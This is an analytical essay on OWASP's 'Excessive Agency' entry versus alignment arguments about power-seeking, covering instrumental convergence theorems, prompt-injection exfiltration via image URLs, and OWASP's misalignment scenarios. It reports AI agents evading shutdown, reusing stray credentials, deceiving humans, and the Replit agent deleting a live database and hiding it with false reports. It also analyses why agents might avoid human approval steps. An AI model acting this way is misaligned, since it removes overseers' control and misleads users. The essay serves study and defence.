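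The mailbox assistant could have a similar gap even with read-only access. Some applications automatically load images that a model's output links to. In an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac, described in the same paper, the web address of an invisible image contained the user's data, so loading the image sent the data to the attacker. If a mail application loads images in summaries, the assistant could leak a private message without sending an email. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 list covers this route under Improper Output Handling rather than Excessive Agency.

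Brooker acknowledges in a footnote that limiting an agent's tools works only if nobody can turn those tools to unexpected uses. Brooker thinks cloud services handle this problem fairly well because their designers already assume that some customers are hostile. Agents that operate a web browser are harder to assess. Rules about individual clicks offer little protection, since the same click might open a menu or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where it is easier to tell reading from deleting.

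Companies may also lose track of their agents. Mend.io, which sells tools for finding AI components, argues that few large companies have a reliable list of which components can act and what they can reach. At PocketOS, there was a limit to what the agent could do, but it was far higher than Crane thought, because Crane did not know the agent could delete the live database.

#### No harmful combinations

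Developers usually write permissions for single actions, while R contains the results of whole sequences of actions. To show what a rule looks like, Brooker's post includes one that lets an agent issue any refund under $500, with no limit on the number of refunds. Under that rule alone, an agent could issue 100 refunds of $499 and give away $49,900, with every request passing the check. Brooker's earlier rule, which allows one refund per order, prevents this because it takes account of refunds already issued.

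Other combinations are dangerous because they can leak private information. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The original mailbox assistant had all three. Read-only access protects well against the attack in OWASP's example because it removes the assistant's obvious means of sending information out.

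Emily Choi-Greene, who runs the security company ClearlyAI, recommends dividing a job among several models with narrower tasks, according to SC Media. This helps if the model that reads untrusted email cannot pass instructions to the model that sends messages. If it can, the developer has to assess what the two can do together.

Ben Hanson of Zenity thinks that step-by-step permissions check the wrong thing. He told the Black Hat security conference that the controls in the PocketOS incident checked whether deletion was allowed, but not whether the user intended it. He wants systems to monitor an agent's intent and to trust the agent less as its behaviour becomes more suspicious. His criticism is fair, but his proposal gives up the main advantage of containment, which is that nobody has to judge what the agent is trying to do.

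Information flow control is an alternative that does not require this judgement. The system labels data by its source and blocks certain movements, such as private email going to an outside address, however many steps they take. Labelling is difficult with language models because a model mixes everything it reads, so the system has to assume that each output may contain information from every input. After a while almost all the agent's output carries every label, and the system must either block useful work or allow exceptions.

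#### An agent that cannot enlarge its access

A model might find a flaw in the software that confines it, or persuade a person to give it more access. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent used a file and a network connection that it could already access.

This condition is the weakest for capable agents. If a tool has a hidden side effect or a harmful combination exists, the developer has underestimated R, but R is still the same for every model. If an agent can break through its limits, R depends on what the agent tries and how skilled it is. The bound then no longer holds for every policy, and the calculation must again include the model's aims and abilities. Switching to a more capable model can also make a safe system unsafe, even if nothing else changes.

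*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this objection seriously, because agents have recently escaped their isolation without an attacker directing them. It argues that such escapes reveal gaps in particular systems, such as a shared service that nobody had properly restricted, and do not prove that containment must fail. It recommends keeping the enforcing software small and single-purpose, to leave fewer places to attack, and designing it to withstand a hostile model.

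That reply is reasonable, but it helps some agents much more than others. The mailbox assistant can request messages from an email service already designed to handle hostile customers, and it cannot run code. A coding agent may be able to write and run its own programs for hours on a machine that depends on large, general-purpose software. Its developer has to close every gap the agent could find, and the next model may find gaps that this one missed.

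## The case that the entry leaves out the agent's own aims

The containment argument is weakest where an agent can expand its own access. Alignment researchers have argued since at least 2007 that capable agents will often have a reason to do this, almost regardless of their task. If they are right, the OWASP entry covers only part of the problem, because it explains how developers can give an agent less power but doesn't mention the agent's own reasons for acquiring more.

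### From useful options to acquired ones

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their goals, avoid damage and acquire resources.

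Omohundro's example, in a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built to play chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would help it play better, and its goal includes nothing about who owns the computers. He also argued that if developers use operating-system barriers to stop a system from rewriting its own code, and rewriting the code would serve its goal, the system will treat the barriers as "problems to solve".

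Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, such as staying in operation or having more resources, raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This assumes that the agents notice these things are useful, which Bostrom expects to become more likely as agents become more intelligent.

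An agent with a modest goal can still have an incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check would make it slightly more confident, so it has no reason to stop if it can get resources without giving anything up and has nothing better to do. This complicates least privilege, which relies on narrow tasks, because an agent may have a use for more resources than its task requires.

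Bostrom qualifies the thesis in ways that matter for present-day agents. Resources may not be worth acquiring if an agent would have to give up a lot to get them or if it faces rivals of similar strength. He also warns that an observer may be able to predict that an agent will seek resources but not how. A developer who removes the tools needed for the obvious plan may therefore leave others that the agent could use in a way nobody anticipated.

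Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, connects the thesis to misalignment. He considers capable systems that make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people and the world. If such a system sometimes plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, he argues, we should expect it by default to sometimes seek power its designers did not intend. He thinks of power roughly as having many options, which make a system more likely to reach an outcome it prefers, and he suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. His examples range from taking control of factories to gaining unauthorised capabilities or sources of information. Using a stray API token would be a mild case.

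### A worked example with four final states

Suppose an agent is partway through a job. It can continue with the access it has, which leads to one final state, or it can acquire an extra permission, which leads to a choice of three other final states. An observer does not know what the agent values, so treats the values of the four states as independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows the values and heads for the best state.

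The four states are equally likely to be the best. The agent can reach three of them only with the permission, so it acquires the permission with probability 3/4, even though the permission has no value of its own.

The expected value of the best available state also rises. With one state it is 1/2. With three, the best value is below x only if all three values are, which has probability x³, so the expected best value is

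∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 3/4

The figure 3/4 appears twice because a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below m with probability m. If one in three attempts to get the permission fails, and failure is worth 0, then trying is worth two-thirds of the best of the three values, and the agent tries with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Enough risk can therefore cancel the tendency to seek the permission, which is a reason to keep access controls and monitoring even if one accepts the alignment view.

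Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into general theorems. They measure power at a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best possible policy collects from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front scales a sum over many steps back to the size of a single reward. If the agent in the example stays forever in the final state it picks, its POWER equals the expected best value, which is 3/4 after acquiring the permission and 1/2 after continuing without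 it.

The theorems do not rely on the uniform distribution, which is an arbitrary choice. Turner and colleagues start with any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards. In the example, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four states. Whatever the values are, 18 of these assignments give the highest value to a state that requires the permission. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an option when, for every starting assignment, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

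Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes. Then ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions, in the sense just given. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

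Turner and colleagues make strong assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. The agent follows an optimal policy, and the environment has the symmetry that lets one set of outcomes contain a copy of another. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

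An optimal agent also does not always choose the move that gives it more POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes a small environment in which one move leads to POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3. The move with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. Similarly, an agent fixing a bug might need more time to seek administrator rights than to fix the bug.

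### Three gaps in the entry

Four sets of actions help to show what OWASP's definition leaves out:

- N contains the actions that the task needs, as the developer understands it.
- G contains the actions that the agent's grant allows.
- A contains the actions that the people it serves have authorised in the situation at hand.
- C contains the actions that the agent takes.

Deleting a file with approval and deleting it without approval count as different actions here. OWASP finds excessive agency when G contains something outside N, whereas an agent overreaches when C contains something outside A. The two tests use different sets, so an agent can pass one and fail the other.

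#### Harm with exactly the access the task needs

Carlsmith uses the example of an AI system that manages an electrical grid to illustrate misalignment without power-seeking. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. The system has not sought power over people or taken any new access. It needs the controls it uses to cut off town B because routing electricity is its job, so an auditor might find nothing to remove.

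OWASP's category of excessive autonomy gives a partial answer, because the developer could require a person to approve any action that would leave a town without electricity. That would be a good rule, but the developer has to think of it beforehand, and it stops one harmful result of the objective without correcting the objective. The system might still favour town A in ways too small to need approval.

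The gap grows as people give agents bigger jobs. Least privilege limits an agent's access to what its job requires, but an agent that administers a company's servers needs administrator rights, and it could do severe damage with them.

#### Access that nobody granted

OWASP treats G as set by the developer, but an agent with a reason to acquire more access may change it. For example, it could use a stray credential or persuade someone to add a permission.

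A generous reading of the entry covers some of these cases. An auditor might count an agent's access to a file that contains a password as an excessive permission. To do so, however, the auditor has to consider what the agent could find and how it might use it, as well as what the developer connected, and this requires judging the agent's skill and persistence.

Persuasion is harder to fit in. Suppose an agent asks for wider access and gives a plausible reason. Once its developer agrees that the task needs this access, it no longer counts as excessive. If the agent exaggerated the need because wider access suited an aim of its own, it has changed N as well as G, and an auditor comparing the two will find no excess.

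#### Whose purpose sets the baseline

OWASP measures excess against what the "intended operation of the system" needs, so the baseline is the developer's purpose. The agent's own purpose affects C, which the definition does not mention. If a company replaces a cautious model with a reckless one and leaves the tools alone, an auditor using the entry will reach the same verdict on both systems.

A defender can reply that the omission is deliberate, since the entry applies regardless of the cause. But it also means the entry doesn't help a company choose between the two models for the same job.

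Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behaviour from ordinary failure, a distinction that OWASP's word "malfunction" blurs. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but it was still trying to do what its designers wanted. The difference may not affect how much access an employer gives an employee, but it matters a great deal when the employer decides whom to keep.

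### Excess in the grant and excess in conduct

Excess can therefore lie in what an agent is allowed to do or in what it does. For example, an assistant that writes briefings for a personnel department may need to read medical notes as part of its job, because some briefings concern sick leave.

| | Conduct within what its users authorised | Conduct beyond what its users authorised |
|---|---|---|
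| **Grant matches the task** | Reads medical notes for a briefing on sick leave | Reads medical notes to guess who would like a standing desk |
| **Grant exceeds the task** | Could delete personnel files but never does | Deletes old personnel files so that it has less to search |

OWASP's entry separates the rows of this table, while an alignment researcher is mainly interested in the columns. An auditor can often identify the row without running the assistant, which is a large practical advantage for OWASP. Identifying the column is much harder, because the auditor has to know what the assistant does and what its users wanted. An auditor is also right to report an unused power to delete files, because an attacker could use it even if the assistant never would.

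But limiting an agent's functions may leave its aims unchanged. If the developer removes the delete function, the assistant can no longer destroy files to save itself work, but it may look for another shortcut that harms users. Carlsmith discusses controlling a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances. OWASP's preventive measures act on the circumstances, and on the capabilities if a tool counts as one, but not on the objectives.

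### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would be useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that a state may seek power without wanting to destroy its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

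This is a serious objection to the predictions of human extinction that Thorstad has in mind, but it does less to defend the OWASP entry. The entry leaves something out if an agent might use a credential it should have left alone. An agent's other values could prevent that too, but values strong enough to stop it from committing a serious crime may not stop it from taking a convenient shortcut, just as many people who would never rob a bank have used a colleague's password.

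Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The agent might spend its time there counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

The four-state example has the same weakness. Suppose that continuing without the permission can end in ten states that differ only in how the agent words its report that it could not finish. If the values are again independent, the best of the 13 states is one of these ten with probability 10/13, so the agent now tends to leave the permission alone. This would mean that developers can make agents safe by giving them trivial choices, unless a sensible agent would value all ten reports about equally. In that case, counting states was already a poor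 guide to its behaviour in the original example.

That criticism seems right for arguments that only count an agent's options, but it is weaker when an observer knows what the extra options are. Ten ways of wording a report achieve much the same thing, whereas the password to a live database lets an agent do things it could not do before.

A further objection is that agents act on the goals they have, not shuffled versions of them. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because there are many other crimes he could commit against her, most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of them, but this does not make him any more likely to commit one. How easily an agent could have ended up with different goals depends on how it learned them, and Turner and colleagues do not model learning. They acknowledge a related limit, which is that designers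 usually try to specify a good reward function.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even if an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. But the result partly supports the alignment view on the smaller matter of extra access, since a permission is often valuable because it gives its holder more choices later.

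Some philosophers have questioned other parts of Bostrom's argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, but the case against the OWASP entry does not need that claim. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, which affects the case more directly. A stray credential might help an agent make a failing test pass while making the user less likely to be happy with the work. Whether the credential promotes the agent's goal depends on whether the agent is aiming to pass the test or to satisfy the user.

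### Whether language models resemble the agents in the theory

A language model does not follow an optimal policy, and its developers do not choose its goals at random. Carlsmith says the step from power being useful to a system to expecting the system to seek it is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. He hopes training will teach systems not to consider plans that involve seeking power, but calls this "a delicate dance", because such a system would have to keep ignoring something it could recognise as useful.

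Thorstad is more optimistic because language models understand a good deal about what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. By contrast, many standard examples of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

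His test shows that GPT-4o could see what was wrong with a monstrous plan, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do. Carlsmith had already replied to this kind of argument by saying that an advanced system will probably understand what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to pursue that. Similarly, an accountant who embezzles money usually knows the rules. A question about giving everyone cancer is also a poor substitute for experiments that test what an agent does when it has spent hours on an error and finds a password that would get it past the problem.

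Turner later extended the theory beyond optimal agents to agents that settle for a good enough outcome and to some policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The extended results depend on whether the process that selects the policy could as easily have aimed it at a different goal. This makes the theory more relevant to trained models, but it doesn't show which goals a particular model has learned.

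### How much of the thesis survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Thorstad and Gallow by defending a more limited version of the thesis. He assumes that an agent maximises expected value and that an observer knows almost nothing about its goals. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus others. He proves that the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

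Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit this definition, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Access to software may come unusually close to fitting it, since an agent that copies a password can generally still do everything it could before. Suppose that in the four-state example the permission leaves the original final state available. Acquiring it is then never worse than doing without, and strictly better with probability 3/4. If the agent chooses at random when the two are equal, it acquires the permission 7/8 of the time. These figures leave out the risk of detection and any reluctance to break a rule, both of which could matter more than the extra options.

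Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices in this way, because agents with different goals need different kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

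| Agent's values | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that only wants to avoid a disaster prefers to rule that disaster out, while an agent that cares about a single prize prefers to make that prize likelier. Similarly, an observer would need to know something about an agent's goals to say whether it would rather read every file in a company or control one server. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents for whom seeking power is risky because many others are about as strong. Most software agents are closer to the second kind.

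*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow differently. It treats a possible human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, so it can derive an incentive to avoid overrides without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction. Its argument applies directly to OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy, because a person who must approve an action can also refuse it. If the argument is sound, an approval step protects users but also gives the agent a reason to avoid that step. Developers should still require approval, but they would also need to know how the agent behaves when someone refuses.

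The size of the incentive matters less if training has given the agent a strong enough aversion to acting on it. Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when power would help it. He suggests that, to an observer who knows nothing about the agent, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. Developers know more, because they can train a model to stay within its limits and then test whether it does.

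## The case that OWASP covers misalignment under other names

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats involving agents, advises developers to train models to refuse harmful tasks, which the Excessive Agency entry does not. The advice appears under the heading Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors. Defenders of OWASP can therefore reply that critics have mistaken one entry for all of its guidance. On this view, Excessive Agency covers the powers a developer grants an agent, while other entries cover how the agent uses them.

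### The lists that OWASP wrote for agents

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who lead OWASP's work on agents, write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project "had already talked about excessive agency" but needed to go deeper into the security of agents.

*Agentic AI*, published in February 2025 and updated to version 1.1 that December, describes 17 threats, T1 to T17. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, also published that December, lists ten risks, ASI01 to ASI10. In announcing the list, OWASP (2025) quoted Wilson as saying that agents bring "a different class of threats" and that OWASP would keep the older LLM list and align it with the new one.

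The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both Top 10 lists as intentionally narrow. This supports the defence, since a list of ten risks has to leave things out. The defence still depends on whether the other entries cover what alignment researchers find missing from Excessive Agency.

OWASP's list for agentic applications at least partly covers one gap, the harm that an agent does with exactly the access its task needs. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of OWASP's review board, quotes the definition of ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, which covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. Carlsmith's electrical grid system, which cuts off one town during storms, would fit this definition.

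Another gap was access that nobody granted. In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) explains under ASI03 that agents often reuse credentials they find in their context, memory or tool responses, even when nobody meant to pass them on. That describes the PocketOS agent better than any example in the Excessive Agency entry. Persuasion comes under ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, whose definition includes "misaligned designs" as well as adversaries.

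These entries describe the harmful acts well but barely explain why an agent would commit them without an attacker. For example, Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI03 with a leaked GitHub token that an attacker tricks the agent into using. T7 and ASI10 come closest to describing the agent's own reasons.

### Two descriptions of misaligned behaviour

An alignment researcher could accept most of what OWASP says about T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors. In the summary table, the threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP adds that it differs from hallucination because the behaviour comes from advanced reasoning rather than random error. Elsewhere in the document, OWASP refers to misaligned behaviour in an agent's "drive to achieve a goal regardless of costs or consequences".

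In the longer description, five pages after the summary, the behaviour occurs "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities or AI's tendency to bypass constraints". This still implies that the model has a tendency of its own, but an attacker has to exploit it, so an agent that broke a rule just to finish its task would not fit the description.

The scenarios that follow agree with the summary. None of the five mentions an attacker:

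- A trading agent puts its profit targets above the rules and makes unauthorised trades or orders restricted materials.
- An agent changes its own availability targets to avoid being shut down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out software, by pretending to have impaired vision.
- A military drone in a simulation treats an operator's order to abort as an obstacle to its mission.
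- An agent trades shares illegally on inside information about a merger.

By contrast, all five scenarios for the preceding threat, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, involve an attacker or a malicious input. The summary is therefore probably the better guide to what OWASP means by T7. The longer description looks like a security template applied to a threat it doesn't fit.

#### Self-preservation and the drone

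OWASP gives the self-preservation scenario one sentence and doesn't explain how it would work. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers might be able to edit each service's uptime target. If it raised the target for its own service, a planned shutdown would count as a violation, and other software might block the shutdown. This could happen without anyone giving the agent a wish to survive, as long as it had a task it couldn't finish while switched off, like the chess robot in Omohundro's argument.

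This is the kind of instrumental goal that critics say OWASP overlooks. However, OWASP cites no source for the scenario and doesn't say whether it has happened. The scenario shows that OWASP recognised the problem, but it isn't evidence that agents behave this way.

The drone scenario needs a correction. OWASP writes that the drone "reportedly" misread the abort command, which led to unintended lethal actions in the simulation. The story comes from a May 2023 talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force. The Air Force then denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. A thought experiment can still illustrate a threat, but OWASP kept the scenario in its December 2025 version without identifying it as a thought experiment.

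#### How OWASP applies T7

*Agentic AI* also works through three example systems, and T7 appears in each of them.

| System | OWASP's example of T7 | Attacker involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Sends out private data while giving the user a normal email summary | Yes, through prompt injection |
| Home security cameras | Approves suspicious access requests so that users do not complain | None steering the agent |
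| Expense claims | Puts speed above security checks and lets fraudulent claims through | Yes, exploiting the agent's processing targets |

The home security agent is a good example of misalignment because it has learned or adopted the wrong priority, and it would have that priority even if no burglar came. In the expense system, the attacker exploits a priority that the agent already has, so both an attacker and a misaligned aim contribute to the loss. The office assistant example is simply a prompt injection, and OWASP could have listed it under Tool Misuse.

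The advice is split in a similar way. In the summary table, OWASP recommends training models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks, and testing whether their outputs are consistent with the expected reasoning. None of the eight preventive measures in the Excessive Agency entry goes this far. OWASP admits that the threat is "at an early stage" and refers to work by Anthropic and OpenAI.

But OWASP's step-by-step playbook for T7 doesn't address training. Its stated goal begins with preventing attackers from manipulating the agent's intent, and its steps include restricting tools, detecting changes in the agent's goals and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Detecting a change of goal helps if the agent started with the right one, but a model that acquired an unwanted aim in training may show no change, because it has behaved that way since deployment.

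### Where OWASP links the threats to excessive agency

For ten of the 17 threats, OWASP's detailed descriptions refer to entries in the LLM Top 10. Three of them mention Excessive Agency.

| Threat | Link to Excessive Agency |
|---|---|
| T2, Tool Misuse | The entry partly covers it, but agents add memory, delegation and more autonomy |
| T3, Privilege Compromise | The entry partly covers it, but agents can also delegate roles |
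| T13, Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | Adversaries can exploit excessive agency through it |
| T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | None |

The missing link for T7 is weak evidence by itself, because six other threats also have no link to the LLM list. Still, the omission fits the view that OWASP never meant Excessive Agency to cover misalignment. Where OWASP sees an overlap, it says the older entry covers the threat "partially" and explains what agents add.

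The trading agent in OWASP's scenario could make unauthorised trades only because it had a tool that allowed them, so its case involves both a bad disposition and, quite possibly, an excessive grant of access. Someone auditing that access would benefit from a link to T7, the threat that covers the disposition. The 2026 version of Excessive Agency refers readers to the agentic list, but the nearest heading there is Rogue Agents, and T7 is in a different document.

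### How far "rogue" means compromised by someone else

OWASP uses "rogue" in two places. T13 in *Agentic AI* covers rogue agents in multi-agent systems. There, the word describes only agents that adversaries introduce deliberately or that arise from compromised components. In one scenario, a rogue agent impersonates a financial approval system to push through fraudulent payments. In another, a compromised agent hides malicious logic in its outputs, and the logic spreads to the agents that read them.

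ASI10, Rogue Agents, is broader. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP defines them as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their purpose or go beyond what they are authorised to do, and that harm, deceive or exploit the agents and people around them. Acting outside an authorised scope is close to overreach. But "compromised" implies outside interference, and "malicious" could describe either an agent that an attacker built or one that developed harmful aims during training.

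Readers have resolved this ambiguity differently. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned", and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shortens the entry to "rogue agent misalignment". The security company Indusface treats ASI10 as misalignment that develops without an attacker, and ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, as the entry for attacks. One example from Aikido, another security company, is an agent that deletes backups to cut costs, with no attacker mentioned.

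Sotiropoulos, who chairs the agentic list, uses both versions in the same set of slides. Rogue agents are "compromised or malicious" in an overview and "misaligned or compromised" on the ASI10 slide. The explanation on that slide still focuses heavily on attacks and faults, listing repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components as causes.

Usage outside OWASP doesn't do much to clarify what "rogue" means. RSIS's *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025) opens with an assistant that researchers hijacked through a calendar invitation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) applies the word to agents that break rules to reach a goal. Trend Micro had already separated these cases in 2024, when it sorted rogue AI into malicious, subverted and accidental types.

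*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of reported agent failures, uses one label, ASI10, for any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope, "including adversary-operated agent use". An agent that obeys a criminal therefore counts as rogue, as does one that disobeys an honest owner, although an alignment researcher would see these as nearly opposite dispositions.

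#### Conduct regardless of cause

On a more generous reading, ASI10 concerns an agent's conduct and deliberately leaves the cause open. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that prompt injection or tampering may start the divergence, but that the entry focuses on how the agent acts afterwards. Its patterns include "goal drift and scheming", in which an agent appears compliant while pursuing a hidden objective. Read this way, ASI10 applies to an agent's conduct regardless of what caused it, much as Excessive Agency applies to the powers an agent was granted regardless of what caused the problem.

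*Rogue agents*, a training course from the security company Snyk, gives the fullest example. A fictional agent called Indexer reads documents from approved repositories and updates a company's search index. One document, which looks like ordinary guidance from a colleague, recommends broader coverage and more weight on what people click. After reading it, Indexer starts following links to other files and ranks security advisories so low that staff can no longer find them. Snyk concludes that rogue agents emerge when "behavioral integrity breaks down, not when access controls fail".

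The example only partly supports that conclusion. Indexer's job was limited to the approved repositories, but its account could read the wider document store, which OWASP calls excessive permissions. Narrower access would have stopped it from reading the extra files, but it could still have hidden the security advisories, because ranking documents was its job. Excessive Agency does leave out the problem of hiding the advisories.

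Snyk proposes that developers write down what an agent is supposed to do, in a form that software can check, and verify regularly that the agent still does it. Its course describes this as checking whether the agent is "still being the thing we authorized", which assumes that the agent behaved as intended at first. If the model had preferred popular documents from the beginning, there would be no drift to detect. A check against the written purpose might still catch the problem, but only if somebody had written that security advisories must remain easy to find.

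### Least agency

The agentic list also introduced least agency, OWASP's extension of least privilege to autonomy. TechRepublic summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for "safe, bounded tasks". According to the security company ThreatLocker, it also means avoiding autonomy where agentic behaviour adds no value.

That last point goes further than the Excessive Agency entry, in which excessive autonomy means a missing check on a high-impact action. Under least agency, a developer also asks whether the job needs an agent. A company that sends the same sales figures to the same managers every Monday can use a scheduled script, which may have bugs but won't look for a password when it meets an error.

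Least agency therefore gives a model's disposition fewer chances to affect the outcome, even if the developer doesn't know what that disposition is. It helps less when the job requires judgement, such as repairing a server fault that nobody has seen before. The developer can still limit how long the agent works alone and which steps need approval, but within those limits the outcome depends on the agent's disposition.

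OWASP's recommended measures for ASI10 mostly deal with that remaining problem by watching the agent and stopping it. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, Velida applies OWASP's seven guidelines to a personal health-data assistant. They include signed logs of every action, separate zones that limit which agents can communicate, "watchdog" agents that check the behaviour of others, and switches that immediately cut off an agent's credentials. Monitoring is one of the main defences here, whereas in the Excessive Agency entry it only reduces the damage.

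Velida nevertheless concludes that the most effective way to limit a rogue agent is to limit what it can do, which is also the remedy OWASP recommends for excessive agency. The assistant has 12 tools, all of which only read data. Velida also lists four ways the assistant might go rogue: a new version of the model behaves differently, the software framework has a bug, someone compromises the model's API, or a deployment accidentally changes the instructions. Of these, only a new model version could plausibly introduce an unwanted aim.

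### The Replit deletion under two headings

Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite a freeze on changes. OWASP has used the incident to illustrate two different risks, with somewhat different accounts of what happened.

*Agentic AI* lists the incident under supply chain attacks. OWASP writes that the agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. It blames poor separation between the test and production environments, tools that ran without a sandbox, and prompts that the system executed without validating.

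Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI10 with a slide about the incident. According to the slide, the agent hallucinated a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted the production database. It then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion, and carried on as if everything were correct. Sotiropoulos attributes the remark that the agent "hid it and lied about it" to Replit's chief executive. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also cite the incident as an example of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

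#### What the supply-chain filing explains

The three causes in *Agentic AI* explain how one mistaken command could destroy live data. If the agent had only had access to a test copy, the same command would have done little harm. A security engineer would make this diagnosis, and it leads directly to a fix.

"Supply chain" is an odd heading for the Replit incident, however. OWASP's other scenario under that heading is an attack in which someone planted an instruction in Amazon's Q coding agent to wipe users' systems. Neither of OWASP's accounts of the Replit incident mentions anyone tampering with a component. Excessive Agency would be a better heading, since the agent had more access than its work required and there was no check on destructive actions.

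The filing also doesn't explain why the agent made changes during a freeze, or why it would try to hide the failure instead of reporting it. Separate environments would have protected the database, but the agent could still have invented test results in the test environment, and a developer might have released faulty software because of them.

#### What the rogue-agent filing explains

Filing the incident under ASI10 draws attention to those false reports, which Excessive Agency does not cover. An engineer who believes the tests passed has no reason to look for a backup. But "misalignment" here mostly names the behaviour and doesn't explain how the agent came to behave that way.

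The Replit incident also fits OWASP's own definitions badly. It is OWASP's best-known example of a rogue agent, but the definition of a rogue agent begins with malicious or compromised agents. Nobody had compromised the agent in either account, and calling it malicious seems a stretch. T7 would better fit an agent that deceives its user without an attacker, but OWASP distinguishes T7 from hallucination, and both accounts start with a hallucination.

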